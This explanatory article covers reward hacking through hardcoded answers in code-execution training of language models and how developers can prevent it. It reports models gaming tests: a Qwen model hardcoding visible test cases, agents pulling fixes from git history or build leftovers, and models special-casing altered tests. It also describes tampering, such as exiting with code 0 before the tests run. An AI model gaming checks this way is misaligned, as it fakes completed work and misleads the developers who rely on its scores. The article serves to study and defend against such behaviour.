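# Hardcoded answers in code-execution training: why a program that prints the expected output earns full reward, and how to prevent it

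## How is a model trained on the output of the code it writes?

Hardcoding means writing a program's expected output into the program itself, as a constant or a table of cases, instead of computing it from the input. Developers now train large language models partly by running code the models write and scoring its output. A program that prints a stored answer therefore earns the same score as one that computes the answer. Researchers consider this a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task the designers intended.

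A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) are used to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Training changes the weights to make some continuations more probable and others less. For most kinds of writing, somebody has to judge which continuations were good, but for code, a computer can do much of the judging by running the program and checking the result.

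Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) used execution in this way to measure models in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. They collected 974 short Python exercises, put three test cases with their answers into each prompt, drew 80 programs per exercise and ran them all against the tests. The same check is now also used in training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) reports that most practitioners regard passing or failing a test suite as the most reliable reward for training models to repair real software repositories.

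### One task, from prompt to weight update

Take a small exercise: find the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1000. The developers store the task together with its expected output, 233168. The model receives the task as a prompt, and suppose it writes this:

```python
total = 0
for k in range(1000):
    if k % 3 == 0 or k % 5 == 0:
        total += k
print(total)
```

One complete attempt like this is a rollout. The training system extracts the program from the model's text and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, compares the printed result with 233168 and gives a score, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then uses the score to adjust the model's weights, and the adjusted model writes the next batch of programs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang,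 Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for language models as this loop of rollout, reward and update, repeated throughout the run.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grader of under thirty lines of Python. The grader writes the model's program and a file of tests into a temporary directory, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the test run reports success and 0.0 if it fails or runs out of time. According to a comment in the code, a production system also needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and network isolation.

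Running the tests at full scale takes heavy engineering. *RLAX* (2025) describes a training system for large clusters and reports that a good contest problem has 10 to 100 test cases, each taking one to ten seconds. Its Codeforces problem set has 9,096 problems and 449,797 test cases, and a typical request to its execution service runs 2,000 pairs of program and input in parallel. Running only a sample of the tests would take less compute, but it easily produces false positives (wrong programs that the grader accepts).

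None of this machinery examines the program's text. Suppose the model had written one line instead:

```python
print(233168)
```

When the sandbox runs a program that prints a hardcoded answer, the output matches the expected output and the program scores 1. A program that computes the answer gets the same score, because only the six printed digits are compared.

### Why the error in the output cannot be passed back

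Neural networks usually learn from a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from its target. The training software uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If a program prints 233165 and is off by 3, why not feed that error back in the same way?

The calculation requires every step from the weights to the output to be smooth, and two steps here are not. The first is writing the program. The model's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, but the program consists of definite characters drawn from those probabilities. With `range(1000)` the loop above prints 233168, with `range(1001)` it prints 234168, and there is no program halfway between them. The second is running the program in the interpreter, the software that executes the code. Changing one character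 can make the output jump, leave it unchanged, or produce an error message instead. *Neural Shape Parsers for Constructive Solid Geometry* (2019), a study of models that write programs for drawing shapes, gives the same two obstacles as its reason for using reinforcement learning.

Some interpreters do let gradients pass through a program's execution. *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (2016) describes interpreters that hold each part of an instruction as a probability distribution over the options and execute the resulting blend of programs. These interpreters run small list-manipulating programs in a representation built for the purpose. When a language model writes Python, an ordinary Python interpreter runs the code, and gradients do not pass through it.

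The result of the run therefore has to enter training from outside, as a number attached to a text. Calculus still applies to the probability that the model gives to the text it wrote. Let p(y | x) be the probability of program y in response to prompt x, and R(y) the score that the program earned. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives the direction in which the average score rises fastest:

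E[ R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over programs that the model samples, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes program y more probable. The reward only multiplies that change. *Learning to Present* (2026) stresses that training never differentiates the reward, so the process that produces it can be discontinuous or opaque. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023), a survey, presents this method as the way to get a training signal from unit tests and compiler messages.

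*Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020) explains that when the score is 1 or 0, the gradient is zero for every sample whose executed result misses the target, so only samples that hit the target change the weights. Developers apply this by using the program's output either to filter the training data or to assign a reward.

### The output as a filter

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many programs, keep those whose output is correct, and train a model to imitate them. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call this a standard method for training agents, which are models that use tools such as a terminal to work through a task in many steps. For software repair, developers discard every run whose patch fails the tests.

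In *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) train a model to write Python programs that answer questions about financial documents containing both tables and prose. First, a large model wrote a program for each of 6,603 training questions, with the dataset's derivation of the answer included in its prompt. The researchers ran each program in a sandbox and kept it only if it executed without error and gave exactly the stored number and scale. They trained a model about a tenth the size on the 5,190 programs that passed. They then had the small model write five programs for each question the large model had failed, and applied the same filter, which added up to 979 examples. Two rounds of training on the filtered programs raised the small model's test accuracy from 46.3% to 87.0%.

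The loss in that study is the negative log-probability of the program's text, given the table, the surrounding prose and the question. It doesn't include the number the program printed. The stored answer is used only to filter examples for the training set. If the large model had written a bare print statement with the right figure and scale, the filter would have kept it, and the small model would have learned to produce those digits instead of calculating them.

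For agents, the text kept for training is a whole working session. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran an open model ten times on each of a set of repair tasks, then trained it for one pass on the 6,548 sessions whose patches passed the tests. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from about 11% to about 20%. Such sessions also contain text that the model did not write, such as error messages and printed results, which developers usually mask out of the loss. In *CRAFT* (2026), the loss multiplies each token's log-probability by 1 if the token belongs to the model's own plan or code, and by 0 if it came from the user, a tool or the program's printed output. The model can therefore read the output in its context without being trained to produce it.

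### The output as a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, bases the reward on the result of running the model's code. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. An automatic check replaces the reward model, a separate neural network that earlier methods trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* also reports that, on grade-school mathematics, the check alone did better than the check combined with the reward model's score.

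Training with a reward can penalize failed attempts, whereas filtering only discards them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a version in which every token of a correct response receives +1 and every token of an incorrect one receives −1, so training makes failed attempts less likely as well as making successful ones more likely. The current model generates the attempts, so the training data changes as the model learns.

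The most common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls it a cornerstone for scaling the reasoning of language models. The system samples a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each one's score with the group's average. Training then makes rollouts that scored above the average more probable and those below it less so. This avoids having to train a second network to estimate how well the model should have done.

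Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, sample eight programs per problem. Their reward for writing a program is 1 if its output equals the stored output on every test input and 0 otherwise. The system shows the model some of the inputs and outputs and withholds the rest. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also uses groups of eight, on 10,239 Python problems. In its notation, z is whether a program is truly correct and r is the reward the checker assigns. Training uses only r, the proxy reward. The true reward is what the grader would assign if it measured the intended task exactly. A hardcoded program can receive a high proxy reward but a low true reward.

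As with the filter, the model is trained on the text it wrote. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which trains agents on complete software repairs, computes the loss only on generated tokens, across all turns of a session, and a successful repair at the end provides the training signal for the whole sequence. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) trains models that run code partway through solving a mathematics problem, and it also excludes the interpreter's output from the loss. So if `print(233168)` earns the reward or passes the filter, the model becomes more likely to write it the next time it gets that prompt.

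### Bugs, heuristics, hardcoding and tampering

The exercise as stated has no input, so a program that prints 233168 answers the question. But the developers wanted the model to learn how to compute such sums, and printing the number doesn't teach that. Most coding tasks make this requirement explicit by asking for a program that takes an input, such as one that returns the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below a given n. The loop needs one small change to handle that, but a program that always returns 233168 is correct only for n = 1000.

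Suppose now that the prompt lists three tests, in the style of Austin's exercises: f(10) should be 23, f(100) should be 2318 and f(1000) should be 233168. These are visible tests, because the model can see them while it writes. (A hidden test is one that it cannot see.) A chain of if statements satisfies all three:

```python
def f(n):
    if n == 10: return 23
    if n == 100: return 2318
    if n == 1000: return 233168
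```

For any other n the function returns nothing at all.

Not every wrong program is of this kind, and studies that don't separate the kinds are hard to compare. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, draws distinctions that fit the running example well.

An honest bug is a mistake in a real attempt. For example, a program meant to sum the multiples of 3 or 5 below n might add the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5, which counts multiples of 15 twice. It would return the wrong answer for n = 100 (2633), but the right answer for n = 10 (23), because no multiple of 15 lies below 10. If f(10) were the only test, the grader would accept the program, giving a false positive even though the program takes no shortcut.

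A heuristic has some real structure and works on many inputs, perhaps all the tested ones, but doesn't solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues describe programs that search exhaustively when the input is small and return a fixed output when it is large. Here, such a program might loop for n up to a million and output 0 for anything larger, to stay within a time limit. They consider heuristics undesirable but don't call them reward hacking, because a heuristic may be the best a model could do when it couldn't find the full solution.

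A hardcoded program supplies the answers to some or all of the test cases directly instead of computing them with a general solution. The if chain stores these answers as constants. A program can also open the test file while it runs and copy the answers out, and Gabor and colleagues put both methods in the same class.

Tampering targets the grader rather than the answer, for instance by editing the tests or the script that runs them. The short grader in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a reward of 1.0 whenever the test process ends with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. A solution file that ended the process with that code before any test started would earn full reward without computing or printing anything.

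Zhang and colleagues draw a general distinction that separates hardcoding from tampering. A check can run as built and still miss part of the task, which they treat as a question of specification adequacy, or the model can interfere with the check, which is a question of verifier integrity. The distinction matters in practice because locking the test files stops a model from editing them but does not stop it from writing an if chain that returns answers given in the prompt. *The Verification Horizon* also lists overfitting to visible tests separately from tampering with the tests or the software around them. The discussion below covers hardcoding and includes tampering only where a study measures both.

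Real code is harder to classify. Gabor and colleagues found that agents often combine a general algorithm with special cases for particular tests, and a heuristic with enough special cases is hard to distinguish from a lookup table.

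## Why does printing the answer score as well as solving the problem?

A scoring rule that uses only a program's output must give the same score to a program that computes 233168 and one that hardcodes it, because both produce the same output.

Let run(p, x) be the output of program p on input x, y the expected output, and L(run(p, x), y) the loss. Assume only that the loss is lowest when the output equals y, as it is for exact match, squared error and a count of wrong characters. A program c that ignores x and prints y has loss L(y, y), the lowest possible. A program s that solves the problem also outputs y, so it has the same loss.

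With n tests, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the total loss is

L(run(p, x₁), y₁) + … + L(run(p, xₙ), yₙ)

A single constant usually fails here, because the expected outputs differ. But a lookup table t that returns y₁ on x₁, y₂ on x₂ and so on minimizes every term and therefore the sum. This works for any finite set of fixed inputs.

The tie also doesn't depend on adding up losses. Let the score be G(run(p, x₁), …, run(p, xₙ)), where G can be any procedure, even a panel of experts examining the printed outputs. The programs s and t produce the same list of outputs, so G receives the same input for both. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the program's text or its output on another input.

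In the running example, f(n) should return the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below n. Here are three candidate programs, with their outputs on the three tests and on one input outside the tests:

| Program | f(10) | f(100) | f(1000) | Tests passed | f(20), untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that adds the multiples | 23 | 2318 | 233168 | 3 of 3 | 78 |
| Always returns 233168 | 233168 | 233168 | 233168 | 1 of 3 | 233168 |
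| Chain of if statements | 23 | 2318 | 233168 | 3 of 3 | nothing |

If f(1000) is the only test, all three programs get the same score. The constant fails the other two tests, but the if chain still scores as well as the loop. The if chain would fail a fourth test, f(20), unless whoever writes the chain knows about the test and adds a line for it.

A finer-grained loss doesn't help. Unlike exact match, squared error gives a program that prints 233165 a better score than one that prints 7, but it still gives every program that prints the target the same score. If a stored answer is wrong, the if chain can even score higher than the loop. For example, if a developer mistyped the last expected output as 233186, the loop would fail that test, and an if chain containing the typo would pass.

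The proof shows only that a hardcoded program with a perfect score always exists. Whether a model will write one depends on its access to the answers and on how training changes its behavior.

A wrong program can also pass the tests without storing the answers. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tests, in which input 2 should produce 4 and input 3 should produce 9. The intended program squares its input, but a poor repair tool might write one if statement for each test. The formula 5x − 6 stores no answers and also passes both tests, but it returns 14 instead of 16 for an input of 4.

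### Why test suites work for human programmers

Developers have relied on finite test suites for decades, and the suites work fairly well even though a lookup table of a few lines can pass one. They work because people who set out to write a program seldom submit a table of the test cases. Instead, they write a nearly correct program with a small mistake.

Software testers call this assumption the competent programmer hypothesis. Cummings (2019), in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, traces it to "Hints on Test Data Selection", a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. Budd, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1980) stated it formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. They write f for the intended function and P* for the function that program P actually computes. A tester would like to conclude that if P agrees with f on every test, then P* = f.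 Except for trivial classes of programs, no algorithm can decide whether a set of tests justifies that conclusion. The four researchers therefore aim to show only that if P passes, then either P* = f or P is "pathological". A program is not pathological if a competent programmer who understands the task well wrote it. The hypothesis is that such a program is either correct or close to a correct program. Mathur (2013), in *Foundations of Software Testing*, similarly says that the programmer lands in the general neighborhood of the correct programs.

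This assumption makes testing much less work, because the tester only has to rule out programs close to P. In mutation testing, the method that Budd and colleagues were studying, the tester makes small changes to P, such as swapping one operator for another, and checks that the tests catch each altered version that behaves differently. If the tests catch them all, they have ruled out P's near neighbors. If the hypothesis holds, the correct program is either P or one of those neighbors, so P must be correct.

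Budd and colleagues work out how many tests this can save. One of their cases is the decision table, a list of rules that match combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions. A table with 20 conditions has over a million possible inputs, but if it has 10 rules, at most 400 tests are enough to distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions, provided (among other things) that each rule leads to a different set of actions. They also consider small LISP programs that can only take a nested list apart and reassemble the pieces. If two such programs contain no redundant steps and agree on a single input whose elements are all different, they agree on every input where both are defined. One test is enough because this fragment of LISP has no constants or if statements, which also makes it impossible to hardcode an answer.

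Python has both, so the guarantee has to come from the programmer's good faith. A lookup table is a pathological program in the 1980 sense, and mutation testing was never meant to catch those. When developers reuse a test suite as a reward, they can no longer assume the good faith that made a few tests enough. A language model trained on a lot of human code will often write what a competent programmer would, but a lookup table that passes the tests earns the same reward.

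### Would a preference for short programs break the tie?

One natural response is to prefer the shorter of two programs that pass. A table needs another entry for every test, whereas a real solution stays the same length. Lyu and colleagues mention code size as a quality measure that may push a synthesis tool toward programs that generalize. Such a rule escapes the equivalence argument, because it looks at the program as well as its outputs. But it favors the real solution only once the table has grown longer, and on the running example it hasn't. Here is the computation as a single Python expression, followed by the table:

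```python
sum(k for k in range(n) if k%3==0 or k%5==0)
{10:23,100:2318,1000:233168}[n]
```

The computation takes 44 characters and the table of answers takes 31, so a rule that prefers shorter programs would choose the table. Adding a fourth test, f(10000) = 23331668, lengthens the table by 15 characters to 46, slightly longer than the computation. With only one test, the constant 233168 is enough, and it takes six characters.

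The number of tests at which a lookup table becomes longer than a real solution depends on the task. Summing multiples is a very simple task, yet a table for three tests is still shorter than the solution. A program that plays legal chess or parses a programming language takes hundreds of lines, so a table for a few dozen tests with one-word answers would be far shorter. Long inputs don't necessarily lengthen the table. If each test input is a list of 100,000 numbers, the table only needs to store enough of each list to distinguish it from the others, which may be just the first number.

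A length rule can also favor programs that are wrong in other ways. In software repair, the shortest patch may remove the code that makes a test fail. Lyu and colleagues describe a test that requires the program to raise no exception (an error signal that interrupts execution). A patch that deletes the code raising the exception passes the test, but the program still has whatever problem the exception was there to report.

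### Padhi's no-free-lunch result

A preference for short programs is a bias, meaning a reason other than the tests to choose one program over another. Some bias is unavoidable, and the question is how much the choice of program has to depend on it. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, answer this for syntax-guided synthesis, in which a tool searches the programs allowed by a given grammar for one that meets a logical specification. The tools they study work in rounds. In each round, a learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and an oracle either proves it correct or supplies a counterexample, which is added to the examples for the next round.

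Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Suppose the intended program takes a digit from 0 to 9 and answers yes if it is below 5 and no otherwise. If the grammar allows only rules of the form "x is less than k", two examples, yes for 4 and no for 5, rule out every wrong program, so the potential for overfitting is zero. If the grammar can express every assignment of yes and no to the ten digits, 256 of the 1,024 possible functions fit those two examples, and 255 of those are wrong. Padhi and colleagues prove that enlarging a grammar can never lower the count, because the larger grammar still contains every wrong program from the smaller one.

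The no-free-lunch theorem converts this into a limit on learners. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of outputs, and let the grammar express k different functions from X to Y. Take any number of examples m smaller than the number of inputs. If k is greater than

Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!

then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve from m examples, although some other learner can. With three inputs, two possible outputs and one example, the sum is 1 + 6 = 7. A grammar that expresses all eight functions exceeds it, so whatever learner is used, one of the eight will defeat it, even if the oracle picks the most helpful counterexample. At the far end, a grammar that can express every function from X to Y contains, for each learner, some problem that takes all |X| examples to solve.

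The finite version of the theorem applies here. Padhi and colleagues also prove a theorem for infinite input sets, but it requires a grammar that expresses uncountably many functions, and Python, like any programming language, has only countably many programs. On any finite range of inputs, however, Python can express every function with a table, if nobody limits the program's length. Wrong programs that pass every test can also be built directly, by adding a line to a correct program that changes its answer on one untested input. Each untested input gives a different wrong program.

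To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems, using six grammars of increasing power. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats and helps prove the program correct. With more powerful grammars, every tool failed on some problems it had solved with weaker ones. For example, when the researchers added multiplication by a constant to the grammar, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems it could solve before.

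Some of this happens simply because there is a larger space to search. The researchers recorded how many rounds one tool, LoopInvGen, needed on each problem. Among the cases where a richer grammar slowed it down, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% and rose in 27%. Only the second group is evidence of overfitting, since an extra round means that the tool proposed another program that fitted the examples but was wrong. On one problem, LoopInvGen took 57 rounds with a moderately rich grammar and 88 with the richest, and found the same invariant both times.

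Overfitting only slows these tools down. The oracle checks each candidate against the full specification, so it would reject a lookup table at the next counterexample. A grader with a fixed list of tests has no further checks to run, so it gives full reward to the first program that passes them. Padhi and colleagues reduced failures by running copies of a tool in parallel on smaller grammars and taking the first solution. It's hard to see how that would work for a model that writes Python, because Python without constants or if statements would also exclude most useful programs.

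### Program repair before language models

Researchers in automated program repair ran into the same problem without any language model. A typical repair tool of the early 2010s took a buggy program and a test suite, generated many small edits, and accepted an edit if the edited program passed. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured how good the accepted patches were. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a reference solution. In the main experiment, the tools were given only the instructor's suite, and the researchers used the other to check whether the patches had actually fixed the bugs.

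Two tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, each made 62,240 repair attempts, covering 778 of the buggy versions with test suites of four sizes and 20 random seeds. They produced a patch in 26% and 31% of attempts respectively, and every patch passed all the tests the tool had. But for both tools, the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Fuller test suites gave better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

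The researchers also swapped the suites, so that the tools worked from the generated tests, and the patches did much worse on the held-out tests. In one run, the assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's version passed five of the six generated tests, and GenProg found an edit that made it pass all six. If the second number is smaller than the first, the edited program usually returns the third, so it gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. On the instructor's suite, the patched program failed two tests, while the original had failed one.

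These tools could not strictly hardcode answers, because they could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. The wrong programs came from selection alone. The tools generated many candidates and kept those that passed the tests, including some that passed for bad reasons. The students overfitted too, and the difference between their fixes and the tools' was not statistically significant. They never saw the instructor's tests, only how many they had passed, so a count of passed tests can mislead even a programmer who doesn't know the expected outputs.

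Smith and colleagues also tested whether smaller patches generalize better. GenProg normally trims each patch to the edits it needs, on the theory that a small patch has less room for special cases. Trimmed and untrimmed patches showed no significant difference in how many held-out tests they passed. Taking a majority vote among several patches for the same bug also made little difference.

A second study from the same year found worse results on larger programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two similar tools. Earlier papers had reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C software. For 37 of those 55, none of the patches gave correct output even on the inputs in the test suite. They had passed because some test scripts checked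 only whether the program ended with exit code 0. GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the remaining 18 defects.

In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues show a patch for PHP that such a script accepted. It replaces the whole program with `main(){ exit(0); }`. This is a larger-scale case of the constant program from the equivalence argument. The script checked only whether the exit code was 0, and the patch returned 0 for every input.

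By the researchers' count, 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches (those that gave correct output on every test) amounted to removing functionality. According to the slides, this usually happened when one test exposed the defect and no other test used the feature, so removing the feature made the failure go away. One patched version of the compression program gzip could no longer decompress any file that wasn't empty. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. Kali produced plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg produced plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2.

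Qi and colleagues also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had got wrong. It found no patches at all. The better tests ruled out the false positives, but GenProg probably could not have generated a correct patch for any of these defects. The competent programmer hypothesis does not hold for automatic patch generation, and Qi and colleagues concluded that test suites good enough for human developers may not be good enough for it.

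Language models can write far more varied patches than GenProg could, including correct ones, but repair researchers still report the problem. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists overfitting to the test suite among the persistent risks of repair with these models, along with patches that suppress a symptom without fixing the fault. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) revisits the 2015 question with language models and repair tasks from SWE-bench. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting follows from undecidability, so no improvement in testing will remove it entirely. Undecidability does rule out a general procedure for certifying programs, but a table can score as well as a solution even when correctness is easy to check. With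 ten possible inputs and three tests, both can pass every test, although trying the other seven inputs would tell them apart.

### When printing the answer is legitimate

In all these cases the developers wanted a procedure, but the grader checked samples of its output. Sometimes developers want the output itself. Suppose the task is to combine 3, 5, 7 and 25, using each once, into an arithmetic expression that equals 105. One program might try thousands of combinations and print `25*(7-3)+5`. Another might only print that expression, because the model worked it out before writing any code. Both programs do the task. The grader can evaluate the expression and confirm which numbers it uses, and it doesn't matter how the model found it.

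Without the second check, the grader would only evaluate the expression and compare the result with 105, so a program could print `105` and pass. Because the target is public in a task like this, matching it can't be the whole test. The difficulty lies in the other conditions, and the grader has to enforce all of them.

Factoring works the same way. Asked for the prime factors of 233168, a program can print 2, 2, 2, 2, 13, 19 and 59. The grader multiplies them together and checks that each is prime, without needing a stored answer. In Padhi and colleagues' experiments, the oracle also checks loop invariants without a reference copy. It checks that a proposed invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the claim to be proved once the loop ends. Any condition that meets all three requirements is a solution, however it was produced.

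The equivalence argument still applies to these tasks. A program that prints the expression gets the same score as one that searches for it, and it should, because the developers asked only for the expression. If they had wanted a solver that handles any four numbers and any target, the printed expression would be a constant in place of a procedure, just like `return 233168`. The same program can be a full answer to one task and a hardcoded answer to another, so a task description has to make clear whether the developers want a single result or a general solver.

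## How does the model get the answer, and how can it be kept out of reach?

To hardcode an answer, as in `return 233168`, a model must have seen the number, remembered it, guessed it or worked it out. Developers have to deal with each of these routes separately. For example, deleting the test files from the workspace doesn't hide the answers if the prompt lists the same tests.

### Tests shown in the prompt

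Developers put tests in the prompt because a short description is often ambiguous. For example, "the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 up to n" doesn't make clear whether n itself counts. The test f(10) = 23 shows that it doesn't, because including 10 would give 33. But if the same tests also decide the reward, a program can earn full reward by printing the answers given in the prompt.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives an example from a training run on MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises (Austin et al., 2021). The task was to combine a list of words and one additional word into a tuple. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it had only two cases to handle and could hardcode them. Its program compared the list with the two lists in the tests and returned the matching tuple, without using the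 additional word. A real solution takes one line, `return tuple(lst + [string])`, so the task's difficulty is unlikely to explain the hardcoding.

The remedy is to keep the examples in the prompt but base the reward on other inputs. A prompt can show f(10) = 23 while the grader runs f(37), which should give 329. Developers should leave the visible tests out of the score, or give the reward only when every test passes. Otherwise, a lookup table with the answers to three of ten tests still earns 30% of the reward. One unseen input exposes a program that is only a lookup table, but more unseen inputs are needed to catch one that mixes a general method with special cases.

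### Test files and finished solutions in the workspace

An agent that repairs software can usually open any file in its workspace, often including the tests. Making the tests read-only does not stop it from copying the expected values. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, some solutions from training rollouts with read-only tests still cheated. Words such as "hardcoded" and "expected" helped distinguish these solutions from honest ones, and 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment.

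The workspace may also contain a finished solution, which is more useful to the model than a list of outputs. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports three cases from training and evaluation. On a task from the web framework Django, the model used the command `git show` to retrieve the developers' own fix from the project's history and changed the function to match. In another environment, it copied a working implementation from `build/lib`, a folder left over from an earlier build. In a third, it recovered the target code from a parallel source directory and then dealt with the import errors.

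This is copying, which needs a different remedy from hardcoding. A copied solution actually computes its outputs, so it passes on any test inputs, including hidden and fresh ones. *Maco-RL* instead removed the sources: Git history that exposed fixes, build leftovers, installed copies of the target projects and parallel source directories. It also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent's edits could not affect the score.

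Developers can test whether an agent looks for answers by planting one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes environments with built-in loopholes, such as a hidden solution file. The software automatically flags any agent that reads the file, so nobody has to judge afterwards what the agent was trying to do. The benchmark applies this method to command-line tasks, following earlier work on text games.

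### Error messages that report the expected output

Test frameworks exist to help programmers fix bugs, so when a test fails they usually print the expected value beside the actual one. If f(1000) returns 0, the message will be something like "expected 233168, got 0". An agent that reads this message and can try again has the answer, even if nobody showed it the test.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets up this situation with problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. A language model altered one unit test per problem so that its expected output was subtly wrong. The model under study then had three attempts, and after each one it received the expected and actual output of every test. A correct program fails the altered test, so in practice the model can pass every test only by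 treating that one as a special case, and the feedback gives it the expected output to hardcode.

The researchers also told models not to hardcode test cases. Across the study's eight settings, instructions of this kind reduced gaming for every model except one whose rate was already low, but the reduction was modest in the coding settings. A command for giving up on an impossible problem also tended to work less well in the coding settings than in a data-entry task.

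Withholding the expected output is safer than asking the model not to use it. A grader can give full error messages for visible tests and report nothing about hidden ones until the work is over. Even a pass or fail result leaks information if the agent can submit repeatedly. For example, if the answer can only be yes or no, one failure reveals it.

### Public tests remembered from pretraining

The sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1000 is the first exercise on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and people have posted the answer many times. A language model may be able to write 233168 without seeing any test, because the number appeared in its pretraining data, the text from which it first learned to predict words. Changing the question can help with this, though cleaning up files and error messages can't. For example, the sum below 1017 is 241233, which probably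 appears on very few web pages.

Software projects publish whole test suites. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, had to deal with this in a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, in each of which an agent builds on its own code over 5 to 15 steps. In one task, the agent implements the Ethereum virtual machine, which executes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and updates it through 14 versions of the rules. The official test cases and their correct results are public, so an agent that remembered enough of them could store the results in a table.

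Zeng and colleagues therefore also grade modified versions of the public cases, with changed gas limits and account balances. Each instruction uses some gas, and a transaction that runs out fails. Changing the limit or a balance can change the result, and a table of answers copied from the public suite is then wrong. A working implementation still computes the correct result. However, the developers need an implementation they trust to compute the new expected outputs.

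Modifying the tests can catch a model that has memorized the outputs, but not one that has memorized working code. In another group of tasks, Zeng and colleagues removed the fast routines from a public library and had the agent speed it up, so a model might reproduce the originals from memory. For one library, simdutf, they measured what share of the agent's added lines appeared word for word anywhere in the original source. The median was 9% and the maximum 21%, though ordinary lines of code often match by chance. When they compared the added lines only with the corresponding original file, the median was 0.2%. They note that this count would miss copied code with new names or formatting, so they can't rule out memorization.

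### Answers that are easy to guess

Some tasks have so few possible answers that the model can guess instead of finding the answer somewhere. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) uses the fact that a blind guess at an m-bit answer succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, so a guess is right half the time. The Ethereum tests compare, among other things, a 256-bit fingerprint of the state of all accounts, which a guess has almost no chance of matching.

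Repeated sampling makes small answer spaces a bigger problem in training. If the model makes eight blind guesses at a yes-or-no question, at least one is right 99.6% of the time. For a single digit from 0 to 9, the figure is 57%. One lucky guess in the group is enough for GRPO to make that guess more likely.

A program that always prints the same answer does even better when that answer is much more common than the others. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, the agent writes an engine that lays out web pages. `display: block` is correct for most elements, so a program that always output it would collect many points if the verifier scored each property separately. Zeng and colleagues credit an element only if all its layout values are correct. Their Lua interpreter tests similarly include programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs every program to completion fails.

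The same measures work for small exercises. Developers can ask for a larger output, include every possible answer among the tests, and give reward only when a program passes every test. With 20 independent tests evenly divided between yes and no, a program that always prints the same answer fails, and one that guesses at random passes about once in a million tries.

### Answers worked out before the program is written

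A model can also find the answer without a leak, and hiding the expected output does not prevent this. Current models usually reason at length before they write code, and they may work out the answer as they do. In the running example, the model might add 166,833 (the sum of the multiples of 3) to 99,500 (the sum of the multiples of 5), subtract 33,165 for the multiples of 15 it had counted twice, and write `print(233168)`.

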